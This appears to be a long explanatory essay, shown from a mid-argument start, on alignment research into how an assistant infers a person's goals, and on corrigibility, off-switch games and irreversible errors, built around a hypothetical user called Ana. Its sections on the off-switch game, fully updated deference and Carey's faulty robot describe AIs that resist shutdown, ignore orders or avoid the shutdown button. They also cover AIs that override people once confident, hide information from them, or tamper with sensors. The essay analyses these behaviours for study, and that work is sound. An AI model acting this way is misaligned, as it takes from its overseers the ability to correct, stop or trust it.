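Here γ is the discount factor, and the mismatch measures how far the person's beliefs about what an action leads to can be from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, a mismatch of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.9. No two policies can differ by more than 20 here, so the limit is uninformative once the mismatch passes about 0.22. Someone who wrongly believes that an open door is locked already has a mismatch of 2. For ordinary misunderstandings like that, the theorem neither rules out a large loss nor shows that one will occur.

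In their simulation, a person walks through a grid towards a pink or a yellow goal, with blocks in the way. Some blocks have light blue notches that she can walk through, but not everyone notices them. In the hardest case, she prefers the pink goal but doesn't notice the notches. She can see a way to the pink goal in only one of three grids, so she goes to the yellow goal in the other two. The method that inferred only rewards gave a high probability that she preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

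One hundred people then watched the same routes and judged which goal each walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70 per cent were right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the reward-only method. Those correlations rest on four cases, and the instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches. The experiment shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know what that person might have missed. Ana's assistant would have to find out for itself what she might have missed, and Rane and colleagues accept that their hand-written list of construals would not be enough in real life.

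### When the assistant's model of the world is replaced

A concept that matches the person's can lose its meaning when the assistant learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model of the world, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The new model makes better predictions, but the agent can no longer work out how good any situation is. An agent's *ontology* is the things its model contains, and an *ontological crisis* occurs when its goal refers to things that the new ontology lacks.

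De Blanc rejects defining the goal by what the agent's sensors register, even though this would avoid the crisis because the sensors stay the same. De Blanc's reason is that people care about the room, and an agent whose only goal was a certain thermometer reading might tamper with the thermometer.

He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state in the new model, the agent works out which states of the old model it corresponds to, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The new state's value is the average value of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. An algorithm searches for maps in both directions such that each model's predictions can be approximated using the other. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts what an action will do there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own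 prediction.

His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the algorithm matched the two ends correctly and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

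The example works partly because the goal is at an end, where the agent can see a wall. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would have given that place a value of 1 and the new middle place a value of about 0.5, making a precise goal vague. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also matches states by how they behave, which may not be what a person cares about. Two people who write to Ana equally often about similar things might be nearly interchangeable in a new model, even though only one of them is her daughter.

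### Valuing things that exist only in one's own model

The same problem arises between two minds even if neither changes. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the fact that people care about things they infer rather than observe. Ana wants her daughter to *be* happy, and a smiling photograph is only evidence of that. Statisticians call the things a model infers from observations *latent variables*. Wentworth claims that a person's values are a function of the latent variables in her own model of the world.

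The variables a person values may not correspond to anything outside her model of the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She doesn't just want to believe that the ghosts are happy, so the assistant can't satisfy her by reassuring her. But if there are no ghosts, nothing it does could satisfy her. Wentworth points out that an assistant that reasons with her model will share its mistakes, while one that uses a better model may not find the things she values in it.

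Ghosts are an extreme case, but Ana's savings raise a similar difficulty. She thinks of money as either safe or not safe. The assistant's model contains several separate risks: the bank may fail, prices may rise, or Ana may need the money before she can withdraw it. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, £10,000 kept as cash for thirty years will buy only what about £4,100 buys today. Nobody can say whether the cash is "safe" without first deciding which of these risks the word covers, and Ana has never had to decide.

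Asking her to rank outcomes has the same weakness as asking her to rate letters, because she can judge only what she notices. In Wentworth's example, an AI that asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds may learn that she prefers worlds where mass killings stay out of the news. If it describes its possible actions instead, she has to predict their consequences, and some of those consequences may involve things she has no concept of, just as someone in the Middle Ages had no concept of genetic engineering.

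Wentworth thinks some concepts, unlike "ghost", match real patterns in the world. Trees form such a pattern, because examining one tree gives useful information about others. Even an alien that thinks very differently could discover and use that pattern. The practical question is how many of the things people care about are like trees.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what a person would believe

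If an assistant's model differs from Ana's, she could try asking it questions in her own terms. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why she may not be able to trust its answers, even if they have always been right before. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks perfect even though the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have represented the theft.

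The natural remedy is to train a second part of the system, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers only in cases simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A *direct translator* finds what the AI's model represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

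Suppose Ana trains a reporter to tell her whether letters really come from her pension fund.

| Letter | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy forgery that Ana would spot | No | No |
| Forgery too good for Ana to spot | No | Yes |

Ana can label only the first two kinds of letter correctly, so her training data cannot separate the reporters. If she labels a good forgery in the data as genuine, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces her mistake.

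Christiano and colleagues consider several possible fixes and look for a case where each one fails. In one fix, a person secretly tampers with the vault and labels the result, since that person knows things that other viewers don't. But a reporter could pass this test by simulating a more careful human, and it would still fail when the trick depended on something no human understands.

Another fix is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. However, the dictionary gets longer as the AI's model moves further from ours, and the translator could eventually become more complicated than the simulator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes limiting the reporter's computation as more hopeful, because a translator can reuse work the AI has already done. The paper does not rule out that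 this would succeed with a well-designed set of training questions.

All these objections describe worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible situation where it fails, and they do not estimate how often such situations would occur. They think a clean break like the one between atoms and quantum fields is unlikely in practice. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which parts of a system's reasoning have no short explanation in human terms.

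### Do capable learners end up with the same concepts?

The severity of these problems depends largely on whether capable learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth thinks they mostly do, a claim he calls the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Babies could not do this if they had to consider every way of dividing up the world, so they must already have likely meanings in mind. Researchers have also found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and have successfully joined parts of separately trained networks.

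Wentworth and Lorell also prove when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be translatable into another's. Suppose Ana and her assistant make the same predictions about two observations, such as measurements of two separate parts of a gas. Her concept must meet two conditions:

1. *Mediation*: once she knows the value of the concept, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
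2. *Redundancy*: each observation is enough by itself to determine the value of the concept.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Ana can work out the temperature from either part of the gas, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing about one part from the details of the other. Suppose the assistant explains the link between the two parts with a concept of its own that also satisfies mediation. That concept must capture everything the parts have in common. This includes the temperature, so the assistant's concept must determine it.

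No weaker condition would give the same guarantee. The assistant might use either the first or the second observation itself as its concept, and Ana's concept has to be recoverable from whichever one it uses, which is exactly what redundancy requires. If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation still holds approximately.

The theorem gives a precise answer, but it is unclear how much of what Ana cares about meets its conditions. A letter from her married daughter about a broken boiler doesn't show by itself that the writer is family, so "family" fails the redundancy condition for letters. An assistant might still be able to translate the concept, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the translation.

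Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects far less agreement. Wentworth describes their differences in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, and Yudkowsky replies in the comments. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of an electron, since that helps to predict the natural world. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. Yudkowsky thinks human values and corrigibility (being open to correction) are both heavily reflective.

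One reply in the discussion is that an AI has to predict people, whose behaviour depends on their values, so a good predictor will probably represent those values. Wentworth later made a more limited version of this point, that an AI might well have the concept "easy for a human to understand" for predicting humans. He was not confident of this, and he did not expect the AI to use the concept in its own thinking as a human does.

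Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* doubts that there is a problem, arguing that any system that can converse with people must be able to use their concepts. Wentworth answers with an imaginary AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It could choose its words by predicting how the listener's body would react to each sound, without using a concept like "family". He doesn't expect real systems to work like this, but the example shows that fluent conversation is weak evidence of shared concepts, for the same reason that correct answers don't show which reporter Ana has.

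Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent. He thinks that if it is right, learning human values, following instructions and accepting correction would all fail, because each requires the system to represent what people mean. Yudkowsky suspects that their main disagreement is about whether current training methods can reliably give an AI the goal its builders intend, even when a suitable concept exists, though Wentworth also doubts that they can.

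### Comparing language models' concepts with people's

Recent experiments offer some support to each side. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how people and language models place words along ten dimensions of meaning. GPT-4, two of its later versions and DeepSeek-v3 all matched people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, as we would expect if better learners converge. But model size explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in similarity, and the improvement was uneven across the ten dimensions.

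Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models on abstract words such as "justice". They asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind, as psychologists had earlier asked people. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and word association. For each of 293 nouns, they compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer.

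The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. Models gave too many word associations and too few feelings, and larger models were not reliably better. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the correlations were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

The models did much better when the question named the dimension. Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on how strongly each related to 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality and time. The best model scored 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models scored higher. The models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when the question doesn't name the dimension. For Ana's assistant, this suggests that asking "is this letter from someone she loves?"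 may get a better answer than asking it to "sort these letters".

High ratings could also come from something like a human simulator, which predicts what human raters would answer. Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside Gemma models and found features that tracked some of the dimensions. When they strengthened these features, the models produced more properties of the matching kind. This is better evidence than the ratings alone that the dimensions play a part in how the models work, but it doesn't show that the models' concepts have the same boundaries as ours.

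*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that language models reproduce the broad layout of human emotion concepts but separate the emotions too sharply. For a typical emotion, different models also agreed with one another more closely than different groups of people did. Asking a model to answer as a person from a particular demographic group changed its answers superficially but did not bring the structure of its concepts closer to people's.

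*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found a similar uniformity in word associations. Models gave less varied answers than a sample of 100 people at every temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) tested. One model, Qwen, behaved like a single person who always gives the most popular answers. Raising the temperature generally made the models' answers less typical of human answers. An assistant built on such a model would probably start with the most common meaning of "family", and Ana would have to tell it about the neighbour.

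## Will an assistant that is unsure of the goal accept correction?

Suppose Ana's assistant is about to move her savings into a new fund when she reaches for its off switch. An assistant with a fixed objective has a reason to stop her, because it can't move the money once it is off. Russell and his colleagues argue that an assistant unsure of what she wants has a reason to let her press the switch, since she would probably do so only if the move were a mistake. Such an assistant would be corrigible without a special rule.

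### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the situation to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If she never makes mistakes, she allows the action only when U is above 0, so

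gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the robot's belief. The first term is the value when someone who knows U chooses, and the second is the value when the robot chooses without knowing U. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that moving the money is worth 10 to Ana and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Moving it without asking her yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she blocks the move when it is bad. The table shows what happens if the assistant becomes more confident or Ana sometimes makes the wrong decision.

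| Belief that the move is good | How often Ana errs | Act at once | Let her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | −2 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% | −2 | 5.3 |
| 99.9% | Never | 9.97 | 9.99 |
| 99.9% | 5% | 9.97 | 9.49 |

In the last row, the assistant overrides her because her mistaken vetoes of good moves lose about 0.5 on average, while bad moves are so rare that catching them prevents an average loss of only about 0.02. With these payoffs and this error rate, the assistant stops deferring once it is more than about 97.4 per cent sure.

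Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U will defer only to a person who never errs. This is sometimes the right behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

gain from deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(she overrides the robot's best guess)

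Responsiveness measures how quickly the chance that she allows the action rises with its value. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if her decision were unrelated to U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when the person has limited rationality, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. Asking also takes up the person's time. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on consultation having no drawbacks. In the third row of the table, asking Ana gains only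 0.02, so even a brief interruption could outweigh the gain.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have made this a general objection, which they call the problem of *fully updated deference*. An assistant defers because the person knows something it doesn't. As the assistant learns, the person's advantage shrinks, and once the assistant thinks it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. It may also resist correction much earlier, because it can foresee that staying on will let it finish learning.

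Suppose the assistant thinks Ana is equally likely to be saving to retire early or to buy her daughter a flat. The right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If she switches the assistant off, she will manage the money herself, which is worth 7 either way.

| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guesses now | 5 |
| Lets Ana switch it off | 7 |
| Stays on, finds out which goal is right, then acts | 10 |

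If the assistant could only guess or accept the shutdown, its uncertainty would make it accept. Staying on to learn, though, is better still. This is harmless, and even good for Ana, if one of the two goals is right. But suppose she wants the money to care for the neighbour who brought her up, and both plans would lock it away. Then she is reaching for the switch for a reason the assistant has not considered, and learning more about flats and retirement will not help.

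*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which sets out the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group, gives a more extreme example. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour, so it asks people, and once they answer "red" it no longer needs them.

### When the true goal is not on the list

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can produce this kind of failure. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct and gives the robot an order. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has put the wrong sign in the robot's reward formula, so that it scores the −50 as +54.

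The faulty robot considers only two values for the risky action, 2 and 54. Both are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It gives the true value, −50, a prior probability of zero, and her protests cannot raise that probability. The disaster happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game. The other 95 per cent of games can add at most 1.9 to that average, so she loses on average however she plays.

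Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown button.

| Remedy | What happens |
|---|---|
| The robot weighs a shutdown order like any other order | The faulty robot ignores it |
| The robot has a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders | The person can stop the faulty robot in time, and the game is worth 0.9 |
| The same rule, but the robot can avoid places where the button works | The faulty robot avoids them |
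| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Even a correct robot shuts down, so the game is worth 0 |
| Shutting down earns the robot what it would have expected from carrying on | This works if avoiding the button has a small cost, and fails if it brings a small benefit |

Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He would prefer a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could fit within an assistance game, but he does not build one.

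The true goal can also be missing from those the assistant considers because the assistant lacks a feature that matters to the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and may obey or disobey each one. If its model of the person is correct, a robot that acts on the preferences it infers does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The more often the person errs, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders are less informative.

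An assistant that disobeys can do harm if its model of the person's goals is wrong. Suppose Ana can choose among three hotels, and the assistant thinks she cares only about price and distance from the station.

| Hotel | Price | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | 1 km |
| B | £200 | 2 km |
| C | £300 | 3 km |

If the assistant scores hotels by adding up weighted features, no weights can make B the single best choice. Someone who dislikes high prices and long walks should choose A, and someone who likes both should choose C. When Ana orders B because it is the only one with a step-free entrance, the assistant can only explain her order as a mistake, and may book another hotel.

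Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

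They also propose a test for missing features. The robot always obeys its first few orders (ten in their experiment). For each one, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone, then checks whether those weights make the order the best action. If its list of features is complete, the order should nearly always pass this check. If orders often fail, the robot obeys all later orders too. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

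The test is useful but doesn't catch every error. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the person repeatedly orders the good action, the robot's predictions appear perfect, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell says that how obedient a system should be depends on how well its designers have identified what matters. He thinks designers have roughly done this for driving. Where they haven't, he recommends that the system generally defer to people for a long initial period.

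### Russell's replies

Russell's main reply, printed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, is that MIRI's example starts from a bad prior. The AI can be sure that people want paperclips only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, the AI would narrow its beliefs gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it had more to learn.

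A broad prior prevents the simplest failure, but it doesn't protect against a wrong model of behaviour. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that Ana wants to smoke and that she wants to stop. It assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, so, as in the Friday example, each evening she smokes multiplies the odds that she wants to smoke by e, and each evening she doesn't divides them by e. If she smokes on 20 evenings out of 30, the odds reach e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. She then orders the assistant to stop buying cigarettes. If the order counts as one more choice, the odds fall only to about 8,100 to 1, and the assistant treats it as a slip. The assistant considered her true goal from the start, but it had no way to represent addiction.

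Russell also disputes the idea that the AI would refuse to be switched off so that it could go on learning. He treats "do nothing and keep observing" as an action like any other, so the AI should ask first unless it is sure that observing is harmless. This answer works if the assistant has considered the person's objection. For example, Ana may want to switch the assistant off because she no longer wants it to read her mail. An assistant that takes this possibility seriously will see that continuing to watch her could itself be harmful, but one whose model omits the possibility will keep reading.

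His third point is that a slightly wrong goal may be good enough. If pursuing it gave people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would still do far better than they could unaided. That is true, but the 99.9 per cent refers to the outcome, and a small error in specifying the goal can greatly change the outcome, as with Carey's robot, which had one wrong sign.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He agrees that a rule for learning human preferences could be much simpler than the preferences themselves, so looking for one is progress. An AI with a perfect rule would not need correction, but if the rule contained an error, the AI would not let anyone fix it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI could end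 up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if that could happen; otherwise Russell's does.

Hadfield-Menell offers another reply in his interview with Filan. If a person's preferences can drift, the assistant never finishes learning them. Suppose Ana's assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that she wants her money moved, but allows a 1 per cent chance each month that she has changed her mind. After three months without new evidence, it is about 97 per cent sure, which is below the 97.4 per cent at which it would override her, so it asks again. Allowing for drift keeps the assistant open to evidence that she has changed her mind, but doesn't help if it misunderstood her in the first place, because it still interprets her answers using the same faulty model. Hadfield-Menell suspects that it is a mistake to build systems that end up behaving as fully rational agents.

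On balance, MIRI's objection defeats the claim that uncertainty alone will keep an assistant corrigible, but uncertainty is still useful. An uncertain assistant with a roughly correct model will accept many corrections that one with a fixed objective would resist, and these may be most of the corrections an assistant of limited ability needs. However, uncertainty cannot make up for a badly wrong model, and Ana most needs the switch when the model is badly wrong.

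### A ceiling on what one action can convey

An assistant can be hard to correct even when the true goal is among those it considers and the person makes no mistakes. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each has one more to add. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

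The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. Someone who wants the first shape must place her block at the side. Someone who wants the second can start with either move, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. Let b be the robot's belief in the first shape before she moves. If she places her block at the side, its new belief is

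b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

At b = 0.2, the new belief is only 0.33. It exceeds one half only if b was above one third.

Suppose the person wants the first shape and b is below one third. If she places her block at the side, the robot still considers the second shape more likely and puts its block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot becomes certain of the second shape and puts its block at the side. Either way, the blocks form the second shape, so she can't get the one she wants. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because she is already perfectly rational in the formula.

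Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. For two goals, suppose that k actions are best for the true goal, and that all of them are among the m actions that are best for the other goal. The robot's belief in the true goal after seeing one of those k actions can rise no higher than

m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

This is always below 1 if the robot starts with any doubt. If the same actions are best for both goals, then m = k and the robot learns nothing.

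A pragmatic robot, which interprets the person's action as a possible message, can remove the ceiling. It models a person who anticipates how the ordinary robot will respond and allows for it sometimes choosing the worse move. The table gives this person's expected reward for each move when b = 0.2 and the ordinary robot follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

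| Shape she wants | She places her block at the side | She places her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| First (two at the side) | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Second (one of each) | 1.32 | 1.76 |

When she was alone, both moves were equally good for the second shape. Now placing the block on top is better, because it makes the ordinary robot certain that she wants the second shape and so makes a mistake less likely. Each shape therefore has its own best move. If a pragmatic robot assumes she is fully rational, it becomes certain of the first shape when she places her block at the side, however unlikely it thought that shape was before.

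The correction has less effect if the robot assumes that she also makes mistakes. With the numbers in the table and β = 1 for the person, placing a block at the side raises the robot's belief only from 0.2 to about 0.31. The belief passes one half only when β reaches roughly 3.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in what they call *action-separable* games. In these games, every goal has at least one signalling action, no action signals two goals, and the person loses no value by signalling. The robot can find the strategy quickly in such games. These conditions exclude the paperclip and staple game, where a nearly indifferent person had to give up a little value to teach the robot. They also exclude games where one action remains best for several goals, because a single move can then only narrow down the possible goals. Lazarski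 and Fisac checked their results by calculation in the block example and did not test them with people.

They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if they don't intend to teach it. This is right about control, but the robot may also make more errors. Suppose b is 0.2 and correctly reflects how often people want the first shape. The ordinary robot always builds the second shape, so it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Now suppose a person who wants the second shape doesn't know that her moves are signals, and places her block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot will then be wrong in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of games. She could have prevented all of these errors if she had known what her moves signalled, whereas nobody could have corrected the ordinary robot. If Ana's assistant worked this way, someone would have to tell her how it interpreted her actions.

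### When the assistant knows things the person does not

So far, we have assumed that the person knows everything she needs to judge the assistant's plan. But Ana's assistant will often know more about her accounts than she does, and she will know things it doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant may then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares.

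In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

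If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell whether she is approving legacy or modern code. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and consults her only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

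If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can tell her all of it. Partial remedies are less reliable, because giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less often, although it never lowers the best achievable value. Giving the assistant less information, or letting the two exchange only short messages, can also make it defer less often. One reason is that the person can learn something from the assistant's decision to wait. In the file example, she can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern, but only because the assistant doesn't ask about legacy code.

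A well-meaning assistant may also restrict what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference as choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects and immediate reward. The paper identifies three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the person's goals might do this.

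The assistant may interfere with what a person sees in order to send her a message. Suppose it can't write to Ana freely but can leave items out of her morning summary, and she has learned that a missing weather forecast means her train is cancelled. She loses the forecast but learns that her train is cancelled, which is more important. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint strategy in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, although individual actions may still hide something. That strategy may also require conventions that no real person would follow.

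An assistant may also interfere to find out what someone prefers. Suppose the seaside hotel is usually quieter and the station hotel is usually cheaper, but tonight the seaside hotel is both. If Ana sees tonight's details, she will choose the seaside hotel whichever she cares about more, and the assistant will learn nothing. If it hides them, she will have to go by what is usual, and the assistant will learn from her choice whether she puts quiet or price first, which will help with later bookings. Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if she can tell it what she prefers.

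The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a new savings account is better for Ana than her old one by either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and the assistant knows which. Ana chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If the assistant tells her the exact figure, she chooses the wrong account 27 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 9, or about 13 per cent overall. If it hides the figure, she judges by the average difference of 5 and chooses wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time. Hiding the figure therefore raises her expected gain from 4.86 to 4.97.

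Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference from deception. If Ana knows the assistant's policy, she can allow for what it hides, and her beliefs will be less certain but still well calibrated. But she is unlikely to know the policy if the supplier keeps replacing the model. She would probably assume the morning summary was complete, and could not object to a plan's drawbacks if the assistant had left them out to make her decision easier.

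## When can a wrong inference not be undone?

Ana can correct most of her assistant's mistakes. If it books the wrong train, she can change the ticket. An error is irreversible if nobody can repair its effects after discovering it, or if it removes the means of discovering or correcting it. The same wrong inference can be harmless in one situation and have permanent effects in another, so the assistant needs to predict what its actions will do as well as infer what she wants.

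### Four ways an error becomes permanent

The assistant may destroy something. If it recognises family by surname and throws away the letters from Ana's married daughter, correcting it will save the daughter's next letter but won't bring back the old ones.

A wrong inference can't be undone if an option closes before anyone corrects it. Suppose Ana's pension fund offers members one chance, ending in June, to pay in for years they missed. The assistant has seen her leave such letters unopened, so it infers that she doesn't care about the pension and files the offer away. In July she still has the money, but she can no longer make the payment. The assistant caused this loss by doing nothing, so holding back can't prevent every permanent mistake.

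Ana may come to depend on the assistant so heavily that she can't take the work back. In his interview with Filan, Christiano says people might find it hard to stop delegating to AI systems because there may be no other comparably efficient way to get things done, and because they may be unsure whether things are going well. He is thinking of a world with perhaps ten AI systems for every human, where the systems could also stop people from reversing course, but both reasons apply to one person as well. After twenty years, Ana may not know which accounts she has or why the assistant chose her insurance. Even if she discovered that it had misunderstood her, she might have nobody else to run her affairs next month.

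Finally, an error that could be repaired for years can become permanent if nobody notices it in time. Suppose the assistant wrongly infers that Ana can't bear any risk. It saves £2,400 a year for her at 1 per cent interest, when she would have chosen a fund that turns out to return 4 per cent. After five years she is about £760 worse off, which she could make up. After thirty years she is about £51,000 worse off and about to retire, too late to make it up.

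Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how soon somebody checks it. If a trash folder keeps files for thirty days, a wrongly deleted file can be recovered only if the user notices within that time. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that AI agents usually decide silently to go ahead, leaving no record of what they didn't know and giving nobody a chance to object.

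Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also describe how uncertainty builds up over a long task, because later steps rest on earlier assumptions. If each of a task's ten steps relies on a separate assumption that is 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. An irreversible action at an early step also limits what anyone can correct later.

### When should the assistant ask?

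Let p be the assistant's confidence that it has understood Ana correctly, L the loss if it acts on a misunderstanding, and c the cost of asking her. If it acts, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, and her answer settles the matter, the cost is c. It should therefore act without asking only if

(1 − p) × L < c

or equivalently, if p is above 1 − c/L. The table applies the rule with c = 1.

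| Kind of loss | L | Confidence needed to act | Expected loss at 95% confidence | Better choice at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable | 5 | 80% | 0.25 | Act |
| Permanent | 200 | 99.5% | 10 | Ask |

If an assistant always acted at exactly the 99.5 per cent threshold, made ten such decisions a year for thirty years, and its errors were independent, it would have a 78 per cent chance of making at least one permanent mistake. Setting L at 200 allows this risk, because it means that Ana would accept one permanent loss to avoid 200 interruptions. If she wouldn't, L should be higher.

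The rule fails when p comes from a wrong model of the person. In the earlier smoking example, after observing Ana for thirty evenings, the assistant put the odds that she wanted to smoke at about 22,000 to 1, because it could not represent addiction. Under the rule, it would then act without asking unless the loss from a mistake exceeded about 22,000. If Ana keeps smoking on most evenings, the assistant will become more confident and even less likely to ask.

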